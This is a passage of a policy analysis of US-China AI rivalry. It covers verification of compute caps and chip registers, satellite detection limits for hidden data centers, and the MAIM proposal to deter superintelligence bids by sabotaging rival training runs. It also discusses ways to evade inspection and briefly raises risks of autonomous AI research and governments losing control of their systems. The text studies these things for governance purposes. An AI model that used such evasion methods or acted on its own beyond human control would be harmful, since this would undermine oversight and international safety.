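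Experts and officials disagree about what a rival could do with such a lead. Sheehan attributes to Bessent the view that China could use superintelligence to disable American cyber and nuclear forces and keep the United States permanently subservient. Sheehan says that nuclear security specialists find this very hard to accept, though he agrees that each country has a real incentive to keep going because the other might. If the specialists are right, Washington could misjudge Beijing for a while without disastrous consequences. But waiting for evidence of a Chinese decision looks reckless if Bessent is right, and officials who believe him will be tempted to act on suspicion.

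Acting on the suspicion that China is pursuing AGI could push Beijing to pursue it. The United States tightened its limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China shortly before the Shenzhen meeting. Such limits slow a government that is set on AGI but may also persuade an undecided one that AGI matters more than it had thought. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said in December 2025 that China's leaders did not yet seem focused on AGI and that he was thankful. He feared what they might do if they started late, because they would have to do more to catch up.

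## AI agreements that do not depend on reading intent

If the United States and China agreed to limit how powerful their AI systems could become, each would want to know whether the other was cheating. Signs that the other country intended to build a forbidden system would be unreliable evidence, because a government that had not decided to build superintelligence would show most of them too.

| Sign | Why it looks suspicious | Would an undecided state show it? |
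|---|---|---|
| Very large data centers | Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips | Yes, because the same buildings run AI services for the public |
| Chip stockpiles | The owner could start a huge training run at short notice | Yes, if it feared losing its supplier |
| Secrecy | It could cover forbidden work | Yes, to protect trade secrets and prevent sabotage |
| Military contracts | They suggest that the state wants AI as a weapon | Yes, because armed forces also buy AI for logistics, translation and drones |
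| Recruitment of leading researchers | Few people can do the work | Yes, because companies compete for them anyway |

An American agency might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that China was surging ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Jason Ross Arnold gives this example in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Analysts could check whether the cloud service has customers, much as the 5Cs test an innocent explanation for nuclear activity. But that would not settle much, since the chips could serve customers this year and train a new model next year.

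Secrecy is weak evidence for the same reason as in nuclear programs. Arnold expects a country that fears sabotage to guard its laboratories closely and perhaps to spread false reports that it is behind. Recruitment might be more informative if well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to a guarded site, but they could be working on codebreaking or missile defense.

### Rules on acts and capacities

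An agreement can forbid certain acts and limit certain capacities, whatever the reason for them. Speed limits work this way, since a police officer with a radar gun can enforce them without knowing why a driver is speeding. In arms control, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

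The most detailed proposal for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a full draft treaty with commentary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence could cause human extinction. Under the draft's definitions, AI development that exceeds the limits without permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Inspectors would therefore only have to show that a state had exceeded a limit, whereas under the Non-Proliferation Treaty they may need evidence of a state's purpose to show that it has broken the rules.

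The assumption would sometimes be false. A drug company might exceed the limit with a model meant only for chemistry. The model's purpose wouldn't affect the inspectors' finding, but it should affect how severely other countries respond.

### What the proposals would check

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements, all of which rely on controlling the specialized chips that AI runs on. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of where the chips are. The paper divides the work into three tasks: stopping monitored chips from doing anything forbidden, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones.

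The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Before starting a run above 10²², a developer would have to hand over its code, give inspectors access to its data and estimate the operations needed. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

The draft also gives each country 120 days to move its large groups of chips into declared facilities and register them. A group counts as large if it is more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

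*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes checking a country's declared uses of chips from ruling out undeclared ones. To check declared uses, inspectors could repeat part of the work and see whether they get the same result. They could also use power meters to estimate a data center's total computing and compare that with what its owner declared. Neither check requires inspectors to judge why the owner did the work.

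Other parts of the draft agreement do require a judgment of purpose.

| Provision | What someone has to establish | Judgment of purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | The number of operations | None |
| Chip register | The number, type and location of chips | None for the count, though the draft also forbids splitting up chips "to evade" registration |
| Monitoring of chips in use | Whether they are training a model or running an existing one | None, since this concerns use and not aims |
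| Approval of declared runs | Whether the methods are on an approved list, and whether the model shows worrying abilities | Little |
| Exemptions, for example for medicine or self-driving cars | Whether the activity is safe | Some, because the applicant may have a second use in mind |
| Sales of chip-making equipment | The risk that the buyer will divert it or leave the agreement | Yes |
| Limits on research | Whether the work leads toward superintelligence | Often |

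The clause on chip-making equipment is the most exposed to the undecided hedger problem. A buyer that has no plan to leave the agreement may form one five years later, by which time it could have its own chip industry. The draft's first article also forbids countries to "seek to develop" superintelligence. If governments tried to enforce that phrase by itself, they would again have to look for a decision that a country might not have made.

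### How long a site needs to cross a limit

Two of the eight proposals would cap training runs at 10²⁷ operations. Suppose a country under such a cap declares a site with 100,000 chips, each able to do 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. Chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they work at 40 percent of full speed. The site then does 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and would take 25 million seconds, or about 289 days, to reach the cap. A site with a million of these chips would take about 29 days.

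The answer is the same whether the site belongs to a chatbot company, an undecided government or a government that has secretly decided to cheat. It also helps others decide how often to check the site. If inspectors came every 90 days, the smaller site could not exceed the cap between visits, but the larger one could complete three forbidden runs. If an intelligence service had a 20 percent chance of discovery each month, as assumed in the earlier example, it would have an 88 percent chance of catching the smaller site in time and only a 19 percent chance of catching the larger one.

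A limit on computing speed can guarantee some warning. Koopmanschap and Barten list a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second, the smaller site's full speed, among the proposals in *Keep the Future Human* (2023). Even if its chips never had to wait for data, a site at that limit would need about 116 days to pass 10²⁷ operations.

Scher and colleagues did a similar calculation to decide which chips to leave unmonitored. They assumed faster, less precise arithmetic and chips working at half speed. Sixteen H100s would then take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the threshold above which the draft requires monitoring, and two years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for the ban.

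The time depends heavily on the cap. The table uses the chips from the invented example and three caps from the published proposals.

| Chips | Cap of 10²⁴ | Cap of 10²⁵ | Cap of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 289 days |
| 1,000,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 29 days |

Better algorithms let a developer achieve more without passing the cap, although they do not change these times. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ operations today, the site with 100,000 chips could train an equally dangerous one in 96 days next year and in 32 days the year after, and both runs would be legal. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind most language models, cut the operations needed to about a seventh.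 The cap therefore has to keep falling, and even then it would not restrict dangerous models that somebody has already trained. Scher and colleagues accept that controlling the use of such models would be more invasive.

A developer could also spread the work over several sites. Working alone, each of ten sites with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ operations. Linked together, the ten would need 289 days with no loss of speed, or 579 days if slow connections halved their speed. The agreement therefore has to count a training run's operations across all sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could exempt data centers with too few chips for large training runs, but warns that progress in linking small sites may make such exemptions unsafe.

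Unknown facilities are the most serious limit, because nobody can do the calculation for chips they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centers with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, which draw some 10 megawatts and need distinctive cooling equipment. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. They think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips can't be ruled out if its owner is actively hiding it. They estimate that about a million of the world's roughly 20 million advanced AI chips might remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners.

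A hidden site with 10,000 chips would need about eight years to exceed a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, but only three days to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. A high cap is therefore much easier to police, but it allows more powerful models and so leaves a smaller margin of safety. To enforce a low cap, inspectors would have to find sites too small to detect reliably.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists would rely on threats instead of waiting for an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state made an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin by covertly interfering with training, then launch cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter such bids.

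The threat does not depend on knowing what a rival would do with superintelligence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that American promises of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. They add that a government might lose control of its system, which would endanger other countries whatever the government intended.

A state would still need to know a great deal about what its rival was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. The state would have to distinguish this from research in which people use AI tools, notice it early enough to act, and know which data centers to disable. It would also have to avoid attacking those that only ran consumer services. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that a balance of this sort would be stable only if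 each side could see enough of the other's work and had the means to sabotage it.

Three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubted that governments would know enough about a rival's AI progress to decide when to attack (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr 2025). Mazarr repeats their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Each side would watch the other so anxiously that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In the AI Frontiers article, Arnold adds that watching chips and data centers can miss the most important advances. In January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised when DeepSeek released a strong model that had needed much less computing power than its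 American rivals.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their plan, and that it would add communication, graduated responses and inspections. They are partly right, because a frightened government might attack a rival's data centers even if nobody had written a doctrine of sabotage. But a government that had publicly threatened to attack would be under more pressure to act on a doubtful report.

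They also deny that deterrence needs precise thresholds. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold. The comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a laboratory could hand its research over to AI with few outward signs.

The critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how quickly automated research would produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft agreement, argues that it might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years, and that states could draw the line earlier if necessary. If Abecassis is right, a rival would have to act before the automated research began, and so would have to guess what the other government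 was going to do.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney raise two other objections to the plan. They doubt that China or the United States could gain a decisive advantage, since the two are probably only months apart. They also doubt that victims could reliably identify and punish a saboteur. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that automated research could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one, and that their plan doesn't require retaliation because states would sabotage a project before it succeeded. The second answer is convincing, but the first depends on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

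The RAND researchers also argued that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop, because the rival would be about as badly off giving up a project as losing it to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still push the rival toward less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on defenses.

Those defenses raise the problem of intent again. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if a rival protected its project against sabotage but refused transparency and negotiations, other states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions". Yet Mazarr recommends that the United States conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack it first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to make American AI more resilient. An undecided government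 could take the same precautions, and might refuse inspectors because they could reveal its weak points to an attacker. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the balance would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare their plan to American preemption of Iran's nuclear work. In June 2025, American and Israeli intelligence still thought Khamenei had not approved a weapon, so the comparison suggests that governments following the plan would also attack undecided states that had come too close.

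The threat of sabotage may be more useful before a government has decided whether to start automated research. A government that expects sabotage has a reason not to start, and a reason to accept inspectors who can show that it hasn't. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states will not rush to allow inspections without a strong cause, and that fear of sabotage could be one. But as with South Africa, threats could also persuade an undecided government that it needs the capability.

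### Innocent programs and judgments of purpose

A capacity rule such as a cap of 10²⁴ operations would forbid much ordinary commercial work, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing sensitive information to inspectors. A critic could reasonably object that a hospital shouldn't lose a better diagnostic model because a foreign government might misuse the same number of chips.

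The critic can add that the agreement still involves judging purposes. If the hospital asked for an exemption, somebody would have to decide whether the model was really for diagnosis.

The best reply is that the agreement replaces a hard judgment with an easier one. Inspectors considering the hospital's request would have the code, the data and the planned number of operations, and they could watch the training. They wouldn't need to predict what a cabinet will want in five years. If they wrongly refused, the hospital would lose a model, whereas a government that misjudged a rival's intentions might bomb the rival's data centers.

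Some of the burden is also avoidable. Under the draft, companies would keep their chips and could still run existing models. Exemptions for self-driving cars and medicine could allow supervised training above the cap.

This reply works less well for research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that some proposals would restrict research as well as computing power, because AI could otherwise keep improving through better data and algorithms. It leaves open which research to restrict. A more efficient way to train a weather model might also work for a general-purpose one. Banning the topic would stop the weather scientists too, while banning only research aimed at superintelligence would require inspectors to question scientists about their aims. The draft partly avoids this by allowing only listed techniques in monitored training runs, but that does not help with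 ideas developed on paper or tested in very small runs.

The cap also has to fall as algorithms improve, and an undecided government could keep its options open by blocking reductions. Under the draft, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either might refuse because it had decided to build superintelligence, wanted to be able to decide later, or had received complaints from its companies.
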